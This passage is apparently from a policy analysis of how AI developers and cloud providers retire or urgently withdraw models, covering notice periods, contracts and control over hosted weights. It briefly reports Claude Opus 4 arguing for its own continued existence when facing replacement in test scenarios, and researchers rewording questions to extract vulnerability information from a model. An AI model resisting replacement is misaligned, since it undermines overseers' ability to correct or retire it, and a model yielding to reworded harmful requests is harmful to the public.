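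Google's policy for the Gemini API appears to be looser than either. According to *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model. Here's what happened next*, an article for general readers, Google publishes shutdown dates that it describes as the earliest possible and gives users the exact date in advance. The article mentions no minimum notice period. If this second-hand account is right, a Gemini customer knows how long a model should last but not how much warning will come before the end. (Google keeps separate dates for models on its cloud platform. Microsoft's *Model retirements* likewise has its own timetable, with an emergency exception for compliance or security issues.)

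### How much notice customers have received

The notice a company gives can differ from the minimum it promises, and both companies publish enough dates to compare the two. The table shows the number of days between announcement and removal for a selection of OpenAI's models and for all the Claude models in Anthropic's deprecation history.

| Model | Announced | Removal date | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
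| Claude 1 and Claude Instant | 4 Sep 2024 | 6 Nov 2024 | 63 |
| Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 Jul 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 Dec 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 60 |
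| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-4-32k | 6 Jun 2024 | 6 Jun 2025 | 365 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 |
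| GPT-4o, later snapshots, and GPT-4.1 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber preview | 5 Nov 2026 | 1 Feb 2027 | 88 |

Anthropic's minimum notice period is now its normal one. Since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days each time, with exactly 60 for Haiku 3. OpenAI is less predictable and sometimes gives more notice than it has to. It gave six months for GPT-5.3-Codex, although it promises only three for such variants. Users of the GPT-5.5 Cyber preview got nearly three months when they might have expected two weeks.

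Since the start of 2024, every model retirement in the two companies' lists has come with at least 60 days' notice. The lists therefore contain no recent example of OpenAI using its safety exception to remove a model quickly.

These figures need some caution because OpenAI has sometimes changed a shutdown date after announcing it. Its deprecation history lists 12 February 2026 as the end date for codex-mini-latest, a small coding model, 87 days after the announcement. A customer's earlier list in *Deprecation notice* gives 16 January, 60 days after the announcement, with a comment that the model was still working on 20 January. The 87-day figure therefore overstates the notice customers could count on when they began to plan.

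OpenAI's lists have also contained mistakes. The forum post that relayed its April email includes a correction that text-embedding-3-small, a model for indexing text, was not being deprecated. In August, OpenAI listed one GPT-4 preview both as shut down in March and as due to shut down in October. It also listed the March 2025 snapshot of gpt-4o-mini-tts, a speech model, as shut down on 23 July, but by November the snapshot was back among the deprecated models, with an end date in January 2027. With months of notice, customers can spot such errors and ask about them. In an emergency, similar errors would cause some customers to lose a model they thought was safe and others to abandon one that still worked.

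Long notice also helps customers less if the recommended replacement is soon withdrawn. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI told users of one transcription snapshot to move to a newer one by 20 January 2027. On 26 August it deprecated the newer snapshot too, with a shutdown on 26 February 2027. A customer that followed the first recommendation would gain 37 days before having to move again.

### The three months for GPT-4o

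OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is the clearest case of a developer falling short of its published minimum notice period. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but announced no changes to the API "at this time" (OpenAI, 2026). Its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, promised advance notice of future API retirements without naming a period. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots in the API on 14 January 2027, together with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

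Customers got 92 days' notice, about half of the six-month minimum, which would have run for 182 days, until 14 April. On 30 October a customer complained publicly that the shutdown lacked the required notice, and by 17 November nobody had replied.

The customer appears to be right. None of the four models has "preview" in its name, and none resembles the chat, coding and research versions that OpenAI gives as examples of specialised variants. In April, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o's first snapshot 184 days' notice, and the later snapshots of the same model do not seem more specialised.

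OpenAI could rely on the exception if it chose the date because of a safety or compliance concern, but it has not mentioned one. A safety concern serious enough to justify shorter notice would be hard to reconcile with selling the models for another three months. A compliance deadline in January would better explain the date. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted to retire these models sooner and did not follow its own policy. It may still postpone the shutdown, as it seems to have done with codex-mini-latest.

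The GPT-4o case suggests that the policy would do little to stop OpenAI from withdrawing a model quickly in an emergency. If the company can halve the notice period for popular models without stating a reason, it is unlikely to keep to the full period when it has a good reason not to. Customers planning for continuity should probably assume that OpenAI usually intends to give six months' notice, but prepare for less.

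### Whether customers can enforce the notice period

Customers might try to enforce the notice period through OpenAI's warranty that its services will conform to their documentation (clause 12.1). They would first have to show that the deprecation policy counts as documentation. It probably does, because OpenAI says in the policy that it announces retirements "in our documentation", and it announces them in the policy itself. In its Service terms, OpenAI also requires customers to use its APIs in accordance with the documentation on its developer site, so it already treats that material as binding on customers.

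It is harder to show that a service can "conform" to a promise of notice. A warranty of this kind normally concerns how a product works. If OpenAI documents that a model accepts images and the model doesn't, the service fails to conform. A notice period is a different sort of statement because it describes how the company will behave in future, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely make that distinction.

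The customer could answer that the date a model stops working is one of its most important properties for anyone building on it. OpenAI even publishes that date in a machine-readable field. This argument works better for a specific shutdown date than for the general minimum. If OpenAI listed a model as available until 14 January and removed it in December, the service would plainly have differed from its description. A customer complaining about the shutdown of GPT-4o has to rely on the general minimum.

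In the test case, OpenAI's position is fairly strong whether or not the deprecation policy is part of the contract. If it is not, the policy gives the bank no contractual right to six months' notice. If it is, the safety exception is also part of the contract, so removing a dangerous model early would be consistent with the documentation. OpenAI could also cite the exception as evidence that customers knew a model might be removed early, which would support its claim that removing one is an ordinary "update" to the services.

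But the exception only shortens a notice period, and it might not override an order form that names the model. A customer who won under clause 12.1 also might not recover much, because OpenAI excludes liability for lost profits in most circumstances.

Anthropic's customers have a weaker contractual claim. Anthropic's commercial terms only count documentation among the Services, so a customer would have to make the strained argument that supplying a document also means promising to do everything written in it. Some legal systems protect people who reasonably rely on a clear public promise even when no contract contains it, but a large company with its own lawyers may struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on a web page the supplier could edit at any time.

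Anthropic's written promise is therefore firmer than OpenAI's because it has no exceptions, but customers would probably find it harder to enforce. Anthropic also promises 60 days' notice before it retires a single model, even though its commercial terms let it end a customer's whole agreement on 30 days' notice.

If Anthropic were the developer in the test case, it could suspend the model without breaking its 60-day promise, because the promise covers only retirement and its policy doesn't list suspension as a state. Anthropic could switch the model off today, announce a retirement date 60 days away, and leave the model off until then. Customers would reasonably call this retirement without notice, but they would at least know when to stop waiting for the model to return, and Anthropic could cancel the retirement if the danger could be fixed. The suspension would still need one of the grounds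 in the commercial terms.

### Keeping the weights after a withdrawal

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The commitment also covers models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it stops running it but keeps the weights in storage, so it could later resume service.

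Keeping a model's weights should make it easier to decide on an emergency withdrawal. If Anthropic withdrew a model over an alarming test result and then found a fault in the test, it could bring back the same model, whose behaviour customers had already checked. The mistake would interrupt service for some weeks. Without the weights, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and managers who feared losing the model for good might wait too long for certainty before withdrawing it.

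Anthropic writes that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but the commitment does not require it to. Storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it ready to answer requests. The bank may not benefit much from the old model's return. If it has spent two months moving its loan software to another model, it may not want to spend two more moving back.

Preserving a withdrawn model's weights also preserves some of the danger. Customers can no longer misuse the model, but a thief who obtained the weights could run them without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic makes no exception for models it considers too dangerous to keep. Stored weights are presumably easier to protect than a working service, since they do not have to be on machines that customers can reach, but somebody has to guard them for as long as the company exists.

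Anthropic had a safety reason for the commitment. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and behaved in what the company calls "concerning misaligned" ways when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to resist retirement if it does not mean deletion. The company also promises to interview each model when deprecating it and to record any preferences the model expresses, but it does not promise to act on them. An emergency withdrawal would leave no time for an interview beforehand, but Anthropic would still have the weights and could hold the interview after customers lost access.

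OpenAI makes no such commitment in its deprecation policy. It must keep some old weights, however, because it could not otherwise offer dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored access after users complained.

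## Who can switch off a model sold through Azure, Bedrock and Vertex

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only on the platforms that Anthropic operates. As of October 2026, Anthropic counts three of these: the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services) and Microsoft Foundry, the model service of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon sets its own retirement schedule for Bedrock, AWS's own model service, and Google Cloud does the same for its equivalent, widely known as Vertex AI.

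Knowing which cloud sells a model is therefore little help in working out who can switch it off. Anthropic runs Claude on Azure, but Microsoft runs OpenAI's models there. AWS customers can buy the same Claude model in two ways, and Anthropic controls only one of them.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the developer can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API | Anthropic | Stop the model |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Stop the model |
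| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Stop the model |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Ask AWS to stop it |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Ask Google to stop it |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Ask Microsoft to stop them |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Probably AWS | Probably ask AWS |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Stop the model |

If Anthropic were the developer in the test case, it could withdraw the model from Azure and half of AWS the same day, but would need the cloud companies' help with the rest. OpenAI would need their help on every cloud. How quickly the cloud companies would have to respond depends on agreements that are not public.

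### Two ways to buy Claude on AWS

When a customer sends a request through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, and AWS, by its own description, handles authentication, access control and billing. Anthropic also manages the quotas that limit how much each customer can use, according to its *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic could stop the model by refusing requests or cutting every quota to zero. AWS could also block customers' access without changing the model.

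On Bedrock, the request stays with AWS. An AWS guide for startups describes the service as "operated entirely by AWS", and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says Anthropic's staff have "no access to the inference infrastructure", the machines that compute the answers. Those machines must hold a working copy of the weights. Anthropic doesn't say whether AWS employees can read or copy them, but AWS could stop serving the model even if they can't.

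AWS sets access conditions separately for each Claude model, so it could presumably cut off access to one without affecting the others. As of November 2026, it offers Claude in 27 regions and through two endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. AWS can probably remove a model from all of them centrally, but a hurried removal could go wrong in more places than it could on a single service.

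Anthropic evidently has some control over how much Bedrock customers can use its models. Customers can request up to five million input tokens (words or fragments of words) per minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that customers who want more need that approval. Anthropic's agreement with AWS must therefore let Anthropic refuse at least some such requests. A right to have a model removed would be a much bigger concession by AWS.

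Anthropic would need AWS to switch off the model at the same time. AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and offered it through both Bedrock and Claude Platform. If Anthropic had switched off only its own platform, a customer could have reached the same model by changing an address and a few lines of code. Some customers would have done so within the hour, and anyone misusing the model would have had a strong reason to do the same.

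Anthropic also needs AWS's help to add filters instead of withdrawing the model. It can write a better filter for dangerous requests, but its staff cannot access the Bedrock machines, so AWS presumably has to install it. Anthropic may also have less evidence of what is going wrong on Bedrock, because AWS promises customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in the filing for its initial public offering that customer verification varies by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users.

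### Claude on Azure and Google Cloud

A Foundry customer signs in through Microsoft and pays for Claude on an Azure bill, but Anthropic runs the model. Microsoft calls Anthropic "the data processor and SLA provider", so Anthropic makes the service level commitment. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation also names Anthropic as the seller. Anthropic can therefore switch the model off without waiting for Microsoft, and most complaints should go to Anthropic.

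Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options for customers, in which Anthropic runs the service on either Azure's infrastructure or its own. With Azure hosting, the weights have to be on Microsoft's machines. As of November 2026, Anthropic offers some of its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models this way, but none of its Fable or Mythos models, which are in its most capable class. Anthropic doesn't say why. Keeping the most dangerous weights off another company's machines would be sensible security, but Azure could equally be short of suitable machines.

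Microsoft can block access to Claude on Foundry before requests reach Anthropic, by removing the model from its catalogue or refusing customers' credentials. So either company can end access without the other's agreement. This is good for safety, though customers may not like depending on two companies.

Some of the "Anthropic infrastructure" belongs to other companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and chips to train and run Claude, and also uses Google's chips. A cloud company could in theory cut off Anthropic's own API by withdrawing the machines. Anthropic can still withdraw a model itself, because it needs nobody's permission to stop its own software on machines it rents.

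The companies have published less about Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic classes it with Bedrock as partner-operated, so Google must have a working copy of the weights and must be the one to stop serving it. Withdrawing Gemini doesn't require a second company in this way, because Google both develops and hosts it. Google's staff who assess the danger might still disagree with those who look after cloud customers, but the company could settle that quickly and internally.

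### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure under a licence. It keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the models itself, so requests from Azure customers don't have to go to OpenAI. If OpenAI switched off a model in its own API, the Azure version would keep running until Microsoft stopped it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have published summaries of the licence but not its text. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. According to a copy of that announcement on Invest24, a financial website, the rights cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

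The apparent safety condition about guardrails would probably not help with the model in the test case, which is dangerous but not AGI. The companies have also not explained who decides whether guardrails are appropriate, or whether OpenAI could use the condition to make Microsoft stop serving a model.

Taking a model off the market might not end Microsoft's rights to it either. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The companies counted models intended only for internal use or research among these methods. If OpenAI withdrew a released model but kept it for its own researchers, Microsoft could argue that the longer licence for models still applied or, failing that, that the research rights covered the model.

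Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft's summary (2026), also published as OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although new ones go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. The summary does not mention guardrails, the expert panel or removing a model, so it is unclear whether the omitted 2025 terms survive.

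A non-exclusive licence gives OpenAI more freedom to sell elsewhere, but it doesn't reduce Microsoft's permission to use the models. It also makes a complete withdrawal harder. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported that the amendment cleared the way for OpenAI's models to run on Bedrock. OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud by then, according to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). If AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock as it runs Claude, OpenAI must persuade AWS as well as Microsoft to switch off a model in an emergency.

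Microsoft seems unlikely to refuse outright to remove a model that OpenAI had called dangerous. Refusing would invite blame for whatever happened next, and Microsoft's own retirement policy already contains an emergency exception for compliance and security issues. Delay is a more realistic worry. Microsoft might reasonably want to see the test results, repeat some of the tests and warn its largest customers before it acted. Each step could take days, and OpenAI may have no contractual right to speed them up.

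### A launch before the safety review

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that Microsoft has not always waited for OpenAI's safety process. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Courthouse News reports her testimony slightly differently, as describing a decision to launch test versions of ChatGPT through the companies' partnership without initial safety or board approval.

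Campbell objected mainly to the precedent and did not think the model posed a huge risk. Her testimony concerns a launch, so it is only indirect evidence about removals. Microsoft may have been relaxed about releasing a fairly harmless model and might be far more careful after a warning. But the episode shows that a partner with a working copy of a model can deploy it before the developer's reviewers have finished.

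TechCrunch describes the board as OpenAI's own. A joint board that could order a removal would solve much of the problem, because the people who had to agree would already know each other and could meet the same day. Microsoft and OpenAI mention no such board in their April 2026 summary, and if one exists, they have not made its powers public.

### What the secret agreements leave unknown

No developer or cloud company appears to have published a term that lets the developer require the removal of a model from a partner-operated platform. Nor does there seem to be a published term that lets the cloud refuse. The distribution agreements that Anthropic has with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are confidential, and so are the full texts of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and AWS. Outsiders therefore cannot know:

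- whether a developer can demand removal for safety reasons, or only ask for it;
- how many hours or days the cloud has to comply;
- whether the cloud may go on serving customers who have bought reserved capacity;
- whether the cloud has to delete its copy of the weights or only stop using it;
- who compensates whom.

A copy that a cloud provider keeps has the same advantage and risk as the weights Anthropic stores after retiring a model, except that another company has to guard it.

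Some of this may become public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its IPO, is dated 26 October. American securities rules generally require a company going public to file contracts material to its business, which could include Anthropic's agreements with cloud providers. But a company may redact confidential terms that it considers immaterial to investors, and these might well include an emergency removal clause that nobody has ever used.

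Tech Jack Solutions reports that the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 also reached Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, which shows that cloud companies can act quickly. But the suspension resulted from a government order, and cloud companies may still be free to ignore a request that comes only from the developer.

### Whether the clouds would cooperate

Without the contracts, the best guide to what a cloud company would do is its incentives. Sales through the three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to the IPO filing as reported by Hindustan Times. Some of that revenue comes through Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic can act alone, so the share that depends on a partner's staff is below 48%, though probably still large.

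The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. They would lose those fees if Anthropic's model were withdrawn, but many customers would switch to a competing model that the same cloud company sells. A cloud company therefore has much less to lose from a withdrawal than the developer. Its main reason to resist would be its own promises to customers, some of whom may have paid for capacity in advance.

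A developer that depends on a cloud provider for computing power will be reluctant to accuse it of delay. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has promised minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves some of that computing capacity idle. OpenAI has committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to CentrumXP, which cites Microsoft's annual report. But a provider expecting that much business also has good reason to respond quickly to a developer's urgent request.

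Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in the developers whose models they sell, but those stakes probably don't let them veto a model's withdrawal. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. In its registration document, Anthropic describes the holders of its Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners" and gives those shares no vote except where the law requires one. If Amazon's stake is in Class N shares, Amazon could not vote to keep a profitable model on sale. Microsoft owns a larger stake, 27% of OpenAI, but its licence gives it more direct control than its shares do.

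A cloud company may also want a model withdrawn before the developer does. Fortune (2026) relays media reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and, by rewording their questions, got it to give out information about software vulnerabilities. They took the finding to the White House, and the government then imposed the export control that led to the suspension. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic first.

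Fortune gives two interpretations of Amazon's behaviour. The researchers may have been worried, or Amazon, which sells rival models on Bedrock, may have welcomed trouble for a competitor. Both could be true. A partner with its own testers and no pride in the model can usefully look for dangers the developer missed. But it can also profit from a false alarm, so a developer would be wise to negotiate who must see the evidence before a partner acts on it. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has done so.

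### Products built on the clouds

Application builders can also remove a model from their products. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lets users of its programming assistant, Copilot, choose among models from several developers.

GitHub can remove a model from Copilot's menu faster than anyone else because it controls the menu, but the model remains available to the cloud's other customers. If the developer or the cloud stops the model first, Copilot's requests to it fail at once unless GitHub has arranged for another model to take over. A clean withdrawal therefore requires GitHub to remove the model from the menu before the developer or the cloud stops it, and ideally GitHub would hear about the withdrawal some hours before its users do.

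Microsoft also builds its own products on these models. It uses OpenAI's technology in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and Claude as the "reasoning core" of a Foundry service for building agents. The licence covers OpenAI's products as well as its models, so OpenAI may have no more power over Microsoft's office software than it has over Azure. But agents that run on Claude through the Foundry service stop working when Anthropic switches off the model.

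Customers can make a dangerous model hard to find in their own systems, because Foundry lets them name each deployment of a model and their software uses that name in its requests. If the bank in the test case has called its deployment "loan-helper", an engineer who searches the bank's code for the model's real name may find nothing. The bank would have to check its Azure account, and a software firm that had built tools for fifty banks would have to check all of its deployments.

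### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its power to withdraw the model. It can delete its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, and a cloud company that offers the model might agree to stop. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them on private machines, without the developer's filters and without telling anyone. The licence may also leave the developer no right to object. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants irrevocable permission to those who comply with it. The developer also has no direct control over a copy of a closed model on Bedrock or Azure, but it knows which company has the copy, has a contract with that company and can contact it.

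## What the three clouds promise their own customers

The agreements between developers and cloud companies are secret, but the cloud companies publish much of what they promise their own customers. In an emergency, a cloud company that removes a model at the developer's request may break those promises. If the bank in the test case bought its reserved capacity from a cloud company and has no contract with the developer, its choice of cloud company largely determines whether it can object to losing the model this afternoon.

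Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early in an emergency. Amazon's lifecycle policy includes a comparable right for only one model, made by OpenAI. Google has little need for such a right because it promises so little notice for individual models.

### Microsoft: eighteen months and an emergency clause

When a model becomes generally available in Foundry, Microsoft normally sets its retirement date 18 months ahead, according to its policy as of May 2026. After 12 months, new customers can no longer get access. Existing customers get at least 60 days' notice of the retirement, and their requests fail once the model is retired. For preview models, Microsoft first sets a retirement date about 90 days ahead, which it sometimes extends, and gives at least 30 days' notice.

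Microsoft does not give every model the full 18 months. In November 2025, it was still giving OpenAI's models a retirement date "not sooner than" roughly one year after launch. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule gives GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the full 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12. The policy allows this because Microsoft accepts that some developers set a shorter life for their models. A developer can therefore influence how long Azure customers keep a model, at least if the developer decides before launch.

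On a model's retirement date, Microsoft automatically moves customers with standard, pay-per-use deployments to a replacement model. Customers with provisioned deployments, Microsoft's form of reserved capacity, must make the move themselves.

On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard deployment, but the June schedule lists 1 October as the retirement date for the same two snapshots. The later date presumably applies to provisioned deployments, which would give their owners six more months with GPT-4o.

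Standard customers can upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, wait until the old one retires, or never upgrade and lose service on the retirement date. Provisioned customers can set up a second deployment and test it before switching, or let Azure shift their traffic over 20 to 30 minutes without downtime.

In an emergency, Microsoft could use automatic upgrades to move thousands of standard customers to a safer model without anyone editing code. The bank, on reserved capacity, would get errors until one of its engineers acted, even though it had paid extra for steady service. However, Microsoft doesn't promise to use automatic upgrades this way. It normally picks the replacement 90 to 120 days before a retirement, but here it would have an afternoon to find a suitable model and enough machines to run it.

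Microsoft may invoke "an emergency retirement with shortened notice" for models with "compliance or security issues". Only Microsoft can invoke it. A developer's request isn't among the stated grounds, although Microsoft could treat the developer's test results as evidence of a security issue.

The clause fits some dangers better than others. A model that attacks outside computers during ordinary work clearly has a security issue, but one that gives good advice on growing pathogens has one only if "security" includes public security, which software companies don't usually mean by the word. Microsoft might have a stronger argument under "compliance", particularly if its licence from OpenAI requires it to stop serving unsafe models. "Shortened notice" also implies some notice, though an hour would arguably be enough. The Azure terms of service, to which Microsoft refers customers for details,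 could widen or narrow the right.

Microsoft has also removed models quickly without mentioning an emergency. Its November 2025 policy promised at least 30 days in a "Legacy" stage and then 90 in a "Deprecated" stage for models from developers other than OpenAI. But the same page lists Jamba Instruct, a model from AI21 Labs, as entering both stages on 1 February 2025 and retiring on 1 March, 28 days later. Microsoft may have adopted the longer periods after that retirement. If they already applied, customers got less than a quarter of the promised time.

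### Amazon: six months, or forty-five days

Amazon has two policies for Bedrock, and a model's launch date determines which one applies. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock, including at least six months' notice before removal. AWS calls the notice period the Legacy state and the removal "End-of-Life".

AWS's *Model lifecycle* contains no general 12-month minimum for later models. Each model's card gives its Legacy period and, where applicable, the earliest date it can reach End-of-Life. The Legacy period is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide on a programmer's blog, advises developers to read the card before committing to a model, since 45 days is less than a quarter.

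The model in the test case has been on sale for eight months. If it launched before September 2026, the older policy applies. Under that policy, if the developer announced the model's withdrawal today, Bedrock customers could expect to keep it for another six months.

The announcement would still have some immediate effect. Once a model is in the Legacy state, new customers can't use it, and existing ones may lose it after 15 days without activity. Nobody can buy new reserved capacity for it or start fine-tuning it. This contains a dangerous model better than deprecation on Anthropic's own platforms, where new customers may still be able to start using one. But it doesn't stop a malicious customer who already has access and keeps using the model.

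AWS and the developer share control of the older timetable. AWS tells customers that it will notify them "when a model provider moves a model to the Legacy state", so the developer decides when the timetable starts and AWS sets its minimum length. After at least three months in the Legacy state, an older model enters what AWS calls public extended access, when the developer may charge more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Barking Iguana reports prices of $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens from December 2025. A developer could set a very high price to drive customers away from a dangerous model, but only after those three months, and anyone planning serious harm might still pay it.

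Some customers may keep access to a model after it reaches End-of-Life. AWS makes an exception for those who have "a private arrangement" with the developer, much as OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A developer withdrawing a model in an emergency would have to cancel those arrangements separately.

AWS has not always given six months' notice. In October 2026 it moved five old Claude models to the Legacy state in several regions, including some in Asia, Canada and South America, and scheduled their removal 31 to 43 days later. It also let extended access begin on the first day, so customers lost the usual three months before a price rise. They may have had earlier warning, because in March AWS had announced the end of one of the five, Claude 3 Haiku, in most other regions, and by April Anthropic had retired all five on its own platforms. AWS does not explain the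 short periods or cite an exception for them.

Neither of AWS's lifecycle policies contains a general exception for security, law or safety, though the policy for newer models contains an exception for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS's service terms or a developer's own licence for its model could still contain a general exception, so the bank's lawyers would have to check both.

### Google Cloud: little notice to shorten

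Google has replaced Vertex AI with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The technology journalist Sheryl Hodge reports that Google will deliver all future Vertex AI services through the new platform, which also sells models from Anthropic and other companies.

According to its lifecycle page as of May 2026, Google Cloud announces a retirement date for its own Gemini models once the next stable version is out. It blocks new access one month before retirement. The page gives no minimum notice period before retirement and no exception for emergencies. Google doesn't need such an exception because it hasn't promised a notice period, so it may have more freedom here than Microsoft has under its emergency clause. Some models do have a "not before" date, which a customer could cite.

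In practice Google has given longer warnings. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Google deprecated 16 endpoints for open models on 21 July 2026 and set their retirement for 21 October, 92 days later. Google also postpones retirements. On 14 September it moved the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027. This gave customers more than five extra months to move, but came too late for those who had already hurried to meet the October date.

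Google also makes a broader promise through a deprecation policy in the customer's agreement, which covers its cloud services but excludes any version or feature that is not yet generally available. For products such as Gemini Code Assist, Google Cloud identifies this policy as the "Discontinuation of Services" clause in section 1 of its terms. According to ConductAtlas, Google must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues "any Service or material functionality". This figure comes from a second-hand summary and is best checked against the clause itself.

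If the summary is right, the bank would want to argue that the model is a material functionality and that Google owes it a year's notice. But Google apparently regards the platform as the service and the models as replaceable parts of it, since it retired the 16 open-model endpoints after three months' notice. Some of those endpoints may have been previews, which the policy doesn't protect. The bank's argument is stronger if its software depends on one model, but Google could reply that the platform offers many others.

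Because the 12-month promise excludes previews, a model's label matters as much on Google Cloud as it does at OpenAI. The newer edition of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* records that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 became generally available on the platform and three Muse models from Meta arrived as previews. If the promise covers individual models at all, it covers Fable 5.2 but not the Muse models.

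Google has written separate terms for its most capable models. Section 34 of its Service Specific Terms covers Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, and section 31 covers a version of Neon for cybersecurity work. A right to withdraw a dangerous model would fit in these sections, but they seem to deal mainly with misuse by customers, since Google directs customers to its page on abuse monitoring for the details. Google's published power to suspend also concerns misuse. According to ConductAtlas, Google can suspend a customer that fails to resolve a breach of its acceptable use policy within 24 hours, but this power does not apply to customers who have followed the policy, even if the model itself is dangerous.

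In September 2026, Google Cloud's guide to partner models listed Claude as available through Google's own endpoints but gave no removal dates or notice period. After the June suspension of Fable 5, a post on the Google Cloud developer forum told customers that the model would "be returning soon". The government had ordered that suspension, so it doesn't show which contractual right, if any, Google would use if only Anthropic wanted to withdraw the model.

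### Anthropic's 2024 contract with Google's customers

An earlier contract comes closest to giving a developer a published right to demand a model's removal from another company's cloud. In March 2024, customers who wanted Claude on Vertex AI had to accept terms directly from Anthropic (2024), although Google hosted the service and collected payment. Clause H.3.a of those terms let Anthropic "require that Google suspend" a customer's use of Claude, in whole or in part.

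The 2024 clause had almost the same grounds as Anthropic's current commercial terms. It had the same weakness in the test case, because a danger to the public is not obviously a risk *to* the Services.

The clause also couldn't bind Google, which was not a party to the contract. The customer agreed in advance to let Anthropic have its access suspended, and accepted that Anthropic would owe nothing for the resulting losses. Whether Google had to comply with such a demand depended on its secret agreement with Anthropic. Still, the words "may require" are fairly good evidence that Anthropic had some power to make Google suspend a customer in 2024, because its lawyers would have been careless to write them if Anthropic could only ask.

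Strictly, the power applied to one customer's access, not the model itself. If Anthropic had used it on every customer at once, Google would have had to act on thousands of accounts or, more simply, switch off the model.

Anthropic normally had to give 30 days' notice before ending access permanently, as it does under its current terms. It also disclaimed responsibility for Vertex and warned customers that Google's changes to Vertex might materially affect their use. So a customer who lost Claude because of a decision by Google would have had to complain to Google.

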